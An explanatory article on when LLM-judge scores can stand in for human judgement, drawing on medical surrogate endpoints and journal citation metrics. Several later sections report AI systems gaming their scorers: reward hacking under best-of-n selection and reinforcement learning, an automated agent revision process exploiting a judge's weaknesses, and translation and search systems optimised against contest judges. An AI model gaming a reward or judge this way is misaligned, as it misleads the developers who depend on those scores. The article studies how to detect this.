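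- Something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Capable models may write well-organised answers that are also correct, so organisation correlates with correctness. A prompt that asks for headings would then raise the score without correcting any errors.
- The treatment improves the surrogate in people for whom it makes no difference. Suppose 80% of the questions to a customer-support system are so simple that any answer will do, while on the other 20% each point of judge score satisfies one more customer in a hundred. A new prompt raises the score by 5 points on simple questions and lowers it by 10 on hard ones. The average score rises by 2 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10), but the share of satisfied customers falls by 2 points (0.2 × 10).

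*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For an LLM judge, they would be that higher-scoring answers are more likely to be good, that the new system has at least as many answers above any given score as the old one, and that the new system's answers are at least as good as the old system's answers with the same score. Ordinary agreement studies provide evidence on the first condition, and the judge's scores can be used to check the second. Checking the third requires human ratings of the new system's output.

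In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested something close to this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. They used a base system to learn how to convert a cheap judge's scores into the ratings of a costlier judge, GPT-5, then checked whether the conversion held for four other systems. It held for three, including one with a different prompt. For the fourth, which they had deliberately made unhelpful, the converted scores were 0.31 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the reference ratings came from GPT-5 rather than people, the experiment shows how a surrogate can fail on an unusual system but not how closely either judge matched people.

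### From patients to product changes

Mårten Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, applies the medical work to AI products in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026). The paper examines when a company can release a change because a judge's score went up, without first running an A/B test, in which some users get the new version at random and the rest keep the old one. The main example is a customer-support agent. An LLM judge decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, but the company cares whether the customer gets by without a human agent and doesn't come back within seven days.

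Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people can make when they call a score valid.

| Claim | What has to match | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The judge's and a person's verdicts on one reply | Human ratings of single outputs |
| Cross-system | The order in which scores and people rank different models | A benchmark and a set of human preferences |
| Unit-level | The score and the outcome for each user within one experiment | Both measures for the same users |
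| Trial-level | The change in score and the change in outcome after each intervention | A record of many past interventions |

Most studies of LLM judges measure item-level and system-level agreement, which correspond to output-level and cross-system validity. Unit-level validity is Prentice's criterion. A decision to release a change depends on trial-level surrogacy, which means that changes in the surrogate predict changes in the outcome across many interventions, where an intervention can be any change to the product, such as a new prompt or model.

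Prentice's criterion can hold perfectly in every experiment even when there is no trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves this with a hypothetical set of interventions that reduces to four equally common types.

| Intervention | Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

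Each intervention affects the outcome only through the score, as Prentice requires. But half of the interventions that raise the score by one point do harm, and so do half of those that raise it by two, so the size of the rise does not help predict the outcome. The example is contrived, because the score's meaning reverses from one intervention to the next. In a real product, a one-point rise would more likely mean a large improvement after some changes and a small one after others.

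A score can also fail Prentice's criterion but still predict an intervention's average effect. Suppose every intervention raises the score and the outcome by the same amount, but through separate mechanisms. A user's score then doesn't account for the intervention's effect on that user's outcome, so the criterion fails. The change in the average score still predicts the change in the average outcome exactly, which is all the company needs for its decision.

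Measuring trial-level surrogacy therefore requires data from past interventions, each of which supplies one change in score and one change in outcome. A developer who uses human ratings rather than user behaviour as the reference measure could take the change in average rating as the outcome. The three prompts that Raina and colleagues compared count as interventions, and the judges ranked them in the same order as the students did. However, three interventions are far too few to establish a relationship.

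### How noise hides a useful relationship

The record of past changes is noisy, because the judge scores a limited number of outputs and each A/B test has a limited number of users. Schultzberg measures trial-level surrogacy by R², the square of the correlation between true effects on the score and true effects on the outcome. In the support example, this R² is 0.6. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 between interventions, and sampling error adds 1, so the measured effects have a reliability of 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and sampling error in the A/B tests adds another 0.09, so the measured effects on the outcome have a reliability of 0.5. The company would calculate an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24, from its records, and might abandon a useful judge because its A/B tests were too small.

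Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects for this, much as dividing by reliability does for a single correlation. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected R² was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected R² was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

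The correction can also make a judge look much better than it is. It assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the outcome, which may not hold if a company measures both on the same conversations. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate of R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Leaving out changes that failed an earlier check can also inflate the estimate, giving 1 when the true R² is 0.6.

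Even with an R² of 0.6, the company in the support example would still need to A/B test about 80% of its changes. This assumes it accepts at most a 10% risk that a change it releases doesn't help, and the same risk that a change it rejects would have helped. Without a test, it could release the roughly 14% of changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 percentage points and reject the 6% that lower it by at least 3.02. With an R² of 0.9, 57% would still need a test.

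These figures assume the company knows the relationship exactly. In simulations with a limit of 5%, 20% of the rules estimated from 100 past interventions broke the limit, compared with 6% of the rules estimated from 400, and few teams have records of that many interventions.

### Mixing different kinds of change

A company could get more data by combining small prompt edits with changes of model, but this can create a relationship between score and outcome that doesn't exist within either group. Suppose prompt edits lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while new models raise both by 3. Within each group, the effects on score and outcome are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1. Combining equal numbers of each adds 9 to both variances and 9 to the covariance, so R² rises from 0 to 9²/(10 × 10), or 0.81. This R² comes entirely from the difference between prompt edits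 and model changes, so the score still can't help the company identify a good prompt edit.

Correlations across a leaderboard of weak and strong models are an extreme case of this. A developer who trusts a two-point gain from a new prompt because of such a correlation is applying it to a different kind of change.

Cardiologists disagree about how far to generalise from the heart drug trial. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that doctors went too far. Most of the trial's patients had recently had a heart attack, and only 19% had received a bypass and another 19% a procedure to open blocked arteries. Guidelines nevertheless advised against flecainide and related drugs for people with other kinds of structural heart disease. Whether or not that caution was justified, evidence that a surrogate works or fails in one group doesn't establish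 that it will do the same in others.

### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After excluding tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, Schultzberg analysed one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests. In each pair, the intervention was switching from the most-viewed headline to the next most-viewed.

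GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Reliability was 0.93 for the score and 0.74 for clicks, so noise should have reduced R² by only about a third. Even after correcting for noise, R² was 0.023, a correlation of about 0.15. An editor could have been 90% sure that a new headline would get more clicks only if the score rose by 134 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test.

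The result is poor evidence against LLM judges in general. The judge rated clarity, and a headline that withholds the point of the story can attract more clicks than a clear one. Schultzberg chose this mismatch between clarity and clicks to show that a precise score can be useless for a particular outcome, and a judge asked to predict clicks might have done better. The analysis also pooled ten kinds of headline change, which Schultzberg warns against. Each kind had only 9 to 27 examples, and none showed a clear relationship. Still, a developer who checked only whether the ratings were repeatable would have missed the problem.

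### How a judge can reverse the direction of a change

A judge can give a worse system a higher score even when it is asked about the right thing. Suppose an AI system's answers either pass or fail, and a new version lowers the true pass rate from 60% to 55%. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. On the old version, both are 0.85. On the new version, sensitivity is 0.90 but specificity is only 0.75, perhaps because the new version's writing style makes the judge more likely to pass an answer. The table shows the results for 2,000 answers from each version.

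| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Good answers the judge passes | 1,020 | 990 |
| Bad answers | 800 | 900 |
| Bad answers the judge passes | 120 | 225 |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 57% | 60.75% |

The judge's reported pass rate rises by almost 4 percentage points even though the true pass rate has fallen by 5. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity had both stayed at 0.85, the reported rate would have fallen from 57% to 53.5%. That fall is in the right direction but smaller than the true one, because the true difference is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.7. A judge that makes many mistakes can therefore still be useful for comparing two versions, provided its error rates are the same for both.

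An ordinary agreement study would probably not reveal the problem. The judge's verdicts match the true ones for 85% of the old version's answers and 83% of the new version's, and kappa barely changes, from 0.69 to 0.66. But on the new version, the judge wrongly fails fewer good answers (110, down from 180) and wrongly passes more bad ones (225, up from 120).

Scoring more answers makes the false result look more certain. With 200 answers from each version, the judge's scores would show the false improvement about 78% of the time, and sampling error would hide it in the rest. With 2,000 answers from each, the scores would show it about 99% of the time.

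A much smaller difference in the judge's accuracy between versions can make a modest improvement look like a decline. In Schultzberg's example, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, but is three percentage points less likely to recognize good answers from the new version. A true gain of 2 percentage points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points. People would have to identify about 870 good answers from each version to estimate the difference in sensitivity to within three points.

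Those human labels have to cover both versions. If a developer measured the judge's error rates only on the old version and used them to correct the new version's score, the estimated pass rate would be (0.6075 − 0.15)/0.7, or about 65%, which is further from the true 55% than the uncorrected 60.75%. Using the new version's own error rates gives (0.6075 − 0.25)/0.65, which is 55%.

### Do journals that gain citations gain respect?

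The equivalent question for journals is whether experts think more highly of a journal after its citations increase. The increase has to be relative to other journals. *Differences in Impact Factor Across Fields and Over Time* (2008) found that about 80% of 4,300 journals had a higher impact factor in 2005 than in 1994, and they can't all have risen in the rankings.

Some expert surveys have been repeated. In *The Perception of Library and Information Science Journals by LIS Education Deans*, Nisonger and Davis repeated a survey from the early 1980s about two decades later, with replies from 37 heads of library schools and 56 directors of research libraries. For the 25 journals in both surveys, the old and new ratings correlated at 0.78 among the heads of schools and 0.86 among the directors. Nisonger and Davis also compared the new ratings with impact factors, leaving out journals that a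 respondent didn't know. The correlation was 0.53 for the heads of schools and 0.27 for the directors. But they did not test whether the journals that had gained citations had also gained respect.

*Global ranking of knowledge management and intellectual capital academic journals* (Serenko and Bontis, 2017) updates a ranking the same researchers produced in 2008 and 2012, again combining a survey with the h-index and g-index. They found that survey scores change faster than citation measures. This is partly because a lifetime h-index cannot fall, so a journal keeps its score even if researchers stop respecting it. A fair test of change would count only citations to recent articles.

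The closest thing to a test is a set of predictions about British university departments. In *Predicting results of the Research Excellence Framework using departmental h-Index*, Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2014) calculated h-indices for departments in four subjects and published their predictions before the 2014 results came out. Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues (2015) then compared the predictions with the results. The table gives the correlation between h-index and overall grade in 2014, and between predicted and actual movement up or down the ranking since the previous assessment in 2008.

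| Subject | Departments | h-index and grade in 2014 | Predicted and actual direction of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 31 | 0.58 | −0.15 |
| Chemistry | 29 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Physics | 32 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sociology | 25 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

In chemistry, the h-index was a good guide to which departments had high grades, but it did not predict which would rise. The results were no better when Mryglod and colleagues used only the grades for publications, where the correlations for movement ranged from −0.33 to 0.20. They called their predictions "wildly inaccurate". A rising h-index would therefore have given a head of department little reason to expect better grades.

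Still, this does not show that real improvements in citations and in grades are unrelated. The samples are small, and the correlation of 0.26 in physics has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.56. The calculation also used only the direction of each movement, so a drop of one place counted as much as a drop of ten.

Changes are also much harder to measure than levels. If a measure is equally reliable on two occasions and its scores vary by the same amount on both, the reliability of the change between them is

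(reliability − correlation between occasions) / (1 − correlation between occasions).

The library directors' ratings correlated at 0.864 across two decades. If each survey had a reliability of 0.9, similar to the agreement between junior and senior researchers in the AI journal survey, the changes in ratings would have a reliability of (0.9 − 0.864)/(1 − 0.864), or about 0.26. Almost three quarters of the variation in measured changes would then be noise. If changes in citations were equally noisy, even a perfect relationship between the real changes would produce a correlation of about 0.26. Journal rankings are so stable that a few repeated surveys are unlikely to settle whether journals that gain citations also gain respect.

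Better data could show that citations and expert opinion are correlated, but not that raising a journal's citations improves it. A new editor might attract better papers, which would raise both measures. By contrast, Stewart and Cotton suggest that promoting the Basket of eight information systems journals raised their impact factors, which could have happened without any improvement in the articles.

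To apply Schultzberg's test properly to journals, researchers would have to follow many journals that each made a deliberate change, such as stricter statistical review, and compare the effect on citations with the effect on blind ratings of their articles. Nobody seems to have collected this data. An AI developer can collect the equivalent from changes it is already making, by having people rate the old and new versions each time.

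## Checking what happens when the score becomes a target

A new version of an AI system can get a higher score for worse answers by accident, because the judge makes different errors on them. The risk grows when people choose changes because they raise the score. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) quotes the usual form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is too strong, since some measures stay useful as targets, but a correlation measured before anyone tried to raise the score can weaken once they do.

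### How a correlation weakens

Suppose a journal's citation score is its quality plus a random error. Quality has a variance of 1 between journals, and the error has a variance of 0.25. The correlation between score and quality is then 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Editors then learn that promotion committees use the score, and some find ways to gain citations without publishing better papers.

Extra citations change the ranking when some editors try harder than others to get them. If every journal gained the same number, the ranking would stay the same. If the extra citations have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to quality, the score's correlation with quality falls from 0.89 to 1/√2.25, or 0.67. Weaker journals may also have more reason to chase citations. If the correlation between extra citations and quality is −0.5, the score's correlation with quality falls to 0.45. A study done before editors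 began chasing citations would not detect either drop.

A journal can gain citations by requiring authors to cite it as a condition of acceptance, a practice known as coerced citation. This works because the impact factor counts only citations to articles from the previous two years. If a journal publishes 50 articles a year, its 2025 impact factor is the number of citations in 2025 to its articles from 2023 and 2024, divided by 100. If the editor requires two more citations to those articles in each of the 50 articles published in 2025, the 100 added citations raise the impact factor by 1. Among the five AI journals compared earlier, that would lift the journal with the lowest impact factor to third place.

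In a citation cartel, several journals arrange to cite one another. Each journal's self-citation rate can stay low, so checking self-citation alone would miss the cartel.

### Self-citation in Italy

The same incentive affects individual researchers when their careers depend on citations. In 2011, Italy introduced rules that tied important career steps to citation metrics. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a response to these rules in national citation data, because it is hard to prove that any one researcher cites strategically.

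In *How Bibliometrics Incentivize Self Citation*, Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2020) measure "inwardness", the share of a country's citations that come from the country itself. A citation counts as internal if the citing and cited papers have at least one country in common. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 250 come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 25%. The measure therefore counts researchers' citations of their own work as well as citations within groups who cite one another.

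Italy's trend changed in the years after the new rules, and Italy became the European country with the highest inwardness, overall and in a large majority of research fields. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is widespread strategic citation through self-citation and "citation clubs".

An official Italian report from 2018 credited the "sophisticated use of multiple indicators" with helping universities converge towards higher standards. Baccini and colleagues, writing in Times Higher Education, called the rise in Italy's citation impact "a mirage". Inwardness helps to choose between these readings, since better research should attract more citations from abroad as well as from home. But inwardness also rises if a country publishes more papers or joins more international collaborations, so it can't show which reading is right. If a paper with one Italian author and nine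 French ones cites Italian work, the citation counts as domestic. Collaboration probably grew in other European countries too, so it does not easily explain why Italy's trend diverged. The timing and the comparison with other countries make gaming the most plausible explanation, but they do not show how much of the rise it caused.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) funded the study. INET's *Exposing Citation Gaming and its Institutional Causes* stresses that the gaming occurred even though Italy used several indicators. This is unsurprising if they all draw on citations. One extra citation can raise both a researcher's total and h-index, so adding the second indicator provides little protection.

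### Expert lists are targets too

Replacing citations with expert opinion would not remove the incentive. Most of the national journal lists in Serenko and Bontis's survey of 463 management researchers combine expert opinion with citation data, and careers depend on them. To graduate, one doctoral student had to publish in a journal graded A on an Australian business list. Another respondent used two lists to collect "publication points" that affected their salary, and a South African researcher's work attracted funding only if it appeared in a listed journal.

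Editors can add citations to a reference list more easily than they can add votes to an expert survey, but researchers can still change what they study to suit a ranking. Several respondents described aiming articles at highly ranked journals that were a poor fit, or choosing publishable research over innovative research. Others blamed politics and favouritism for the rankings themselves. The Basket may also have affected its journals' impact factors, which would be a milder example of a list changing what it describes.

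Only 22% of respondents thought that ranking lists were accurate, and 46% thought they were not. But 71% found them useful, including 61% of those who considered them inaccurate. So a ranking can keep guiding behaviour after people stop believing in it. People whose institutions used lists made up 42% of those who called lists useful and 63% of those who called them harmful, which fits the idea that compulsory use does more damage. However, these are opinions from one broad field, and the survey did not measure how often people gamed the lists.

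Australia dropped the journal grades from its national research assessment in 2011. According to Serenko and Bontis, many independent observers had questioned the list's credibility. The grades, which experts had given to 20,712 journals, correlated with citations in every broad field, but a strong correlation did not keep them in the assessment. Doubts about credibility are not evidence of gaming, though, and the episode better illustrates how hard it is to get researchers to accept an official ranking.

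Human evaluators' votes on AI answers can become a target in the same way. If voters prefer longer answers, a developer who trains a system on those votes may get longer answers rather than better ones.

### Optimising an AI system against a judge

A developer can optimise for a judge's score by having a system write several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or by training the system to produce high-scoring answers more often. The scorer is often a reward model, trained on human preferences to predict which answers people would like.

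A small flaw in the judge can matter a lot when there are many answers to choose from. Suppose the true quality of a system's answers averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge adds random error with the same standard deviation. One answer in 100 also has a feature that makes the judge give it 100, although its true quality is 30. The table shows what happens when the developer always keeps the answer with the highest score.

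| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 50 |
| 4 | 66 | 56 |
| 16 | 79 | 58 |
| 64 | 91 | 49 |
| 256 | 99 | 33 |

At first, choosing by score improves quality, because most high-scoring answers really are better. But with 64 answers to choose from, there is a 47% chance that at least one has the misleading feature, and the judge then picks it. The score keeps rising while quality falls below its starting level. A random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none with the feature, so an agreement study could easily miss the problem.

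*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes research showing that this pattern of improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of such selection methods. It also covers the best-known experiments on the subject, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that the gap between the score and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger.

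*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that their "true reward" came from a second, held-out reward model rather than from people. They compared its scores with those of the optimised reward model, which let them easily measure the gap at many levels of optimisation. The comparison shows how the two models' scores diverge, but not how soon human ratings would fall.

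*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment in which researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, a method that makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers also became about 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

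The decline began early. The table gives results from three points in the first tenth of training, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions.

| Training step (of 476) | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

The rising score clearly hid a decline, but it is less clear that a good measure became a bad one. The correlation between the reward and whether answers were correct stayed near zero throughout training and often dipped below it, so the reward may never have been a good measure of correctness.

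*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more direct test of LLM judges, in which an automated process repeatedly revised an AI agent to raise its score. The process exploited a weakness in the judge because that was easier than doing the task better, although nothing had directed it to the judge's weaknesses. The researchers tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its prompt over six rounds, using 54 collections of code that experts had labelled, but this did not solve the problem. In another part of the work, a judge tuned on ten cases learned to match those ten rather than human judgement in general. Human labels used to tune a judge therefore can't also test it independently.

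According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the process, but each round helps less than the last. Experiments reviewed in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) show that people can also deliberately make some judges reward empty or irrelevant text.

### A translation contest with two rankings

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) offers a rare chance to compare automatic and human rankings of the same translation systems. In 2025, the organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one. It averaged five measures, two from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from smaller models trained to predict human ratings of translations.

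Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the ranking might favour systems optimised for the measures it used. Some teams had used the ranking's judging prompt as a reward during training. Professional annotators and other experienced bilingual raters then marked errors in the translations and, for most language pairs, scored the translations from 0 to 100.

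*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it on a larger version of one of the three trained measures and on the contest's judging prompt, run with a different language model. People ranked it lower in most pairs, and the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows results for translation from English into five languages. Except for Italian, the human rankings also include a professional human translation. A range means the differences within it were not statistically clear.

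| Target language | Shy's automatic rank | Shy's human rank | Shy's human score | Gemini's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The Arabic result probably has another cause. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that automatic measures tend to miss, and several other systems also scored below 4. The remaining rows are better evidence of over-optimisation. Kocmi and colleagues note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used automatic measures in training or to choose between translations. But people rated Shy only after its developers had optimised it, so we cannot tell from the contest whether the training made its translations better or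 worse. Shy was the best of the small open systems in ten language pairs, so the training may well have helped.

Averaging five measures did not prevent the error because most of them shared it. For Czech, all three trained measures scored Shy above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini slightly higher, in line with people's preference. The same split appeared for Egyptian Arabic. An LLM judge may therefore be more reliable if the developer has not used it in training, but two language pairs are weak evidence, and Shy's developers had used the same prompt.

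The automatic ranking also helped determine which systems people would evaluate, usually 18 per language pair, so a good system that scored poorly could have missed the human evaluation. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously broken ones, and not to release a preliminary automatic ranking.

### When a search system contains the judge

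Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about whether LLM judges can replace people, and much of the dispute is about what happens when systems are optimised for the judges' scores. Traditionally, human assessors read the passages that competing systems return and grade how relevant each one is to the query. UMBRELA, an open-source tool, uses GPT-4o to assign those grades.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) compared UMBRELA with fully manual assessment on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams in a contest run by the US standards agency NIST. The queries were new, so the model could not have learned the right grades during training. The two methods ranked the search systems very similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89, and Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual assessment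 for this purpose.

Clarke and Dietz disagreed, partly because tau was only 0.51 among the 20 best systems. They also pointed to an entry from a University of Waterloo team that used an LLM's relevance judgments to order its results, aiming to exploit the automatic evaluation. The entry ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment.

Most competitors would have a more innocent reason to use a judge. If UMBRELA can recognise relevant passages, a search engine can use it to move them to the top. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team did this, by reordering each system's results according to UMBRELA's grades. Human assessors' grades showed that the reordering consistently improved the results, but it also made UMBRELA much less useful for ranking the systems.

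| | Original systems | After reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Tau with human ranking, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs of systems ranked in opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| Tau with human ranking, top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. The high scores are almost automatic, because the same UMBRELA grades determined both the order of the passages and the score for that order.

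Some of the fall in tau may have a less worrying cause, which is that the reordering also made the systems more alike and so harder to rank. Human assessors had fully graded only 27 of the 301 queries, so their ranking of the best systems is noisy too. But neither point explains the inflated scores. Upadhyay and colleagues' result and Clarke and Dietz's simulation can both be right, because few systems contained a judge in the contest behind the first, whereas all of them do in the simulation. The simulation is the better guide to future contests if more search engines adopt LLM judges.

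A system can benefit even if it doesn't contain the exact model used as the judge. Balog and colleagues found that LLM judges significantly favoured search systems that used language models to rank results, although they found no bias towards text written by AI. Ranking results and judging their relevance are also very similar tasks. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested models built to reorder search results and found that, when used as judges, they agreed with human assessors at least as well as UMBRELA in about 40% of cases.

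As a precaution, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* keeping a family of models for evaluation only, though they warn that models from different families may share training data and therefore biases. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports, found that using a different model family and tying the evaluation to source documents protected it in one test of circularity. Dietz and colleagues also point out that researchers usually validate judges on older systems. A good result on those systems doesn't show how the judge will score new ones that developers have built with its help.

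### A check before and after optimisation

The most direct safeguard is to compare the judge with people twice, once on the system before optimisation and once afterwards. The developer needs to keep a copy of the original system. Both versions should then answer new questions that played no part in the optimisation, and people should rate the answers blind. Suppose each version writes 300 answers, with these results:

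| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge passes | 60% | 80% |
| Answers people pass | 60% | 66% |
| Judge's excess | 0 points | 14 points |

The judge's score rises by 20 points, but the score from human evaluators rises by only 6. With 300 answers per version, the human gain has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. The growth in the gap between the two scores is much clearer. It is 14 points, with a margin of about 7.5 if the judge and people disagree on 20% of answers before optimisation and 26% afterwards. The developer would know that optimisation had inflated the judge's score, but not whether the system had improved.

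Agreement on single answers is also worth checking, because a judge can become worse at telling good answers from bad ones while its average stays accurate. If kappa falls from the first comparison to the second, the developer can no longer use scores from the original system to decide how far to trust the judge.

A single comparison at the end of training may come too late. In the legal experiment, accuracy had fallen from 50% to 33% before a tenth of the training was over, so a small check at that point could have let the developer stop the run early. Each check needs new questions and ratings. If the developer uses the results to adjust the judge or choose between versions, those ratings become part of the optimisation, and the next check needs another set.

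## Where the comparison with journal rankings fails

A developer can show blind raters the old and new versions of an AI system because both versions still exist, but nobody can rerun a journal's last ten years under a different editor. Citation metrics and LLM judges also differ in other ways, some of which make an LLM judge a safer substitute for people than a citation metric, and some a riskier one.

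| | Citation metric | LLM judge | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Researchers' decisions to cite | A model's estimate | Citations |
| Contact with the text | None | Reads the output | Mostly LLM judges |
| Pace of change | Journals change over decades | Developers replace systems and judges within months | Citations |
| Room for experiment | Little | Anyone can rerun or reprompt a judge | LLM judges |
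| Relation to what it scores | Usually separate | Judge and system may share a developer or training data | Citations |
| Standards other than opinion | None | Answer keys, software tests and proof checkers, for some tasks | LLM judges |

### Actions and estimates

A citation records something a reader did, while an LLM judge's verdict is a model's estimate of how good an output is. The reason for a citation may be trivial, but a journal with thousands of them has clearly played some part in other people's research. A librarian who uses citation counts without a survey therefore still knows something about how researchers use a journal, whereas a developer who never checks a judge against people has no evidence about users. The closest equivalent to a citation in AI evaluation is a record of user behaviour, such as whether a customer comes back with the same problem.

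Thelwall (2025) points out in *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* that citations are not useful for recent research and mainly reflect influence on other scholars rather than rigour, originality or benefits to society. An LLM judge, by contrast, can score an output seconds after a system writes it, and a developer can ask it to assess rigour alone.

The wording of a text can sway an LLM judge, but it has no direct effect on a journal's impact factor. Thelwall and Kousha (2024), in *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT score 100 articles from each of 1,300 journals, then looked at journals with surprising results. The *Journal of Attention Disorders* had the lowest average of the 32 psychology journals, although national ranking lists mostly placed it high. They suspect that it lost marks because its abstracts don't explain why the research matters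 outside academia.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured several biases in five judge models and found that style bias was the largest. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 and mostly favoured text with headings and other formatting over plain prose, while position bias never exceeded 0.04.

Style can correlate with quality, so a link between style and scores does not prove bias. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) compares how features such as readability and abstract length relate to ChatGPT's scores for research articles and to experts' scores. If a feature is associated with higher scores from ChatGPT but not from experts, bias is the more likely explanation.

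### Repeating a measurement, and how long it lasts

A developer can run an LLM judge repeatedly on the same outputs, but citation analysts can't ask the same researchers to cite all over again. Han and Kim ran about 500 comparisons three times each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times for every comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 for 87% and GPT-6 Luna for 81%.

Averaging several runs reduces this variation. When Thelwall used ChatGPT to score research papers, the average of two runs of the small model GPT-4o mini was a better guide to quality than one run of GPT-4o, at a fifth of the cost.

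A developer can also rewrite a judge's instructions. Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias, one of which improved Claude Sonnet 4's results by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The Gemini model had the highest agreement of any combination tested, at 71.0%, compared with 69.5% for the best combination using a leading model. That gap could easily be luck, especially since Soumik chose the best of dozens of combinations. But the Gemini model cost about a fifteenth as much, so it would be the better choice even if the two were equally accurate.

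But such rapid change also makes a validation go out of date sooner. Experts' ratings of journals change so slowly that a study comparing them with citations stays relevant for years. Han and Kim used votes from mid-2025, and by the time they ran their judges in autumn 2026, most of the judges were newer than the systems they were judging.

Unfavourable results also go out of date as models change. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) had language models score statements in which British university departments describe their research environment. In one field, the Spearman correlation with experts' scores was 0.67 for GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for ChatGPT 5. A university that had rejected LLM scoring after testing GPT-4o mini would have needed to test it again with the newer model.

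Providers may also update or retire a model. Han and Kim's five judges are all proprietary, so the researchers published every verdict in case nobody can reproduce them later. A developer can often detect an unannounced update by periodically rescoring a fixed set of outputs, but needs human ratings to tell whether the update made the judge better or worse.

### Judges that favour their own relatives

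LLM judges often come from the same companies as the systems they score, and a model sometimes judges its own answers. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality deserves.

Arena published *Self-preference of AI judges* in September 2026. According to Han and Kim, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from that year, each of which an Arena visitor had voted on. Most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Han and Kim's own results by provider were more mixed. Three of their five judges favoured their own company's systems, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite.

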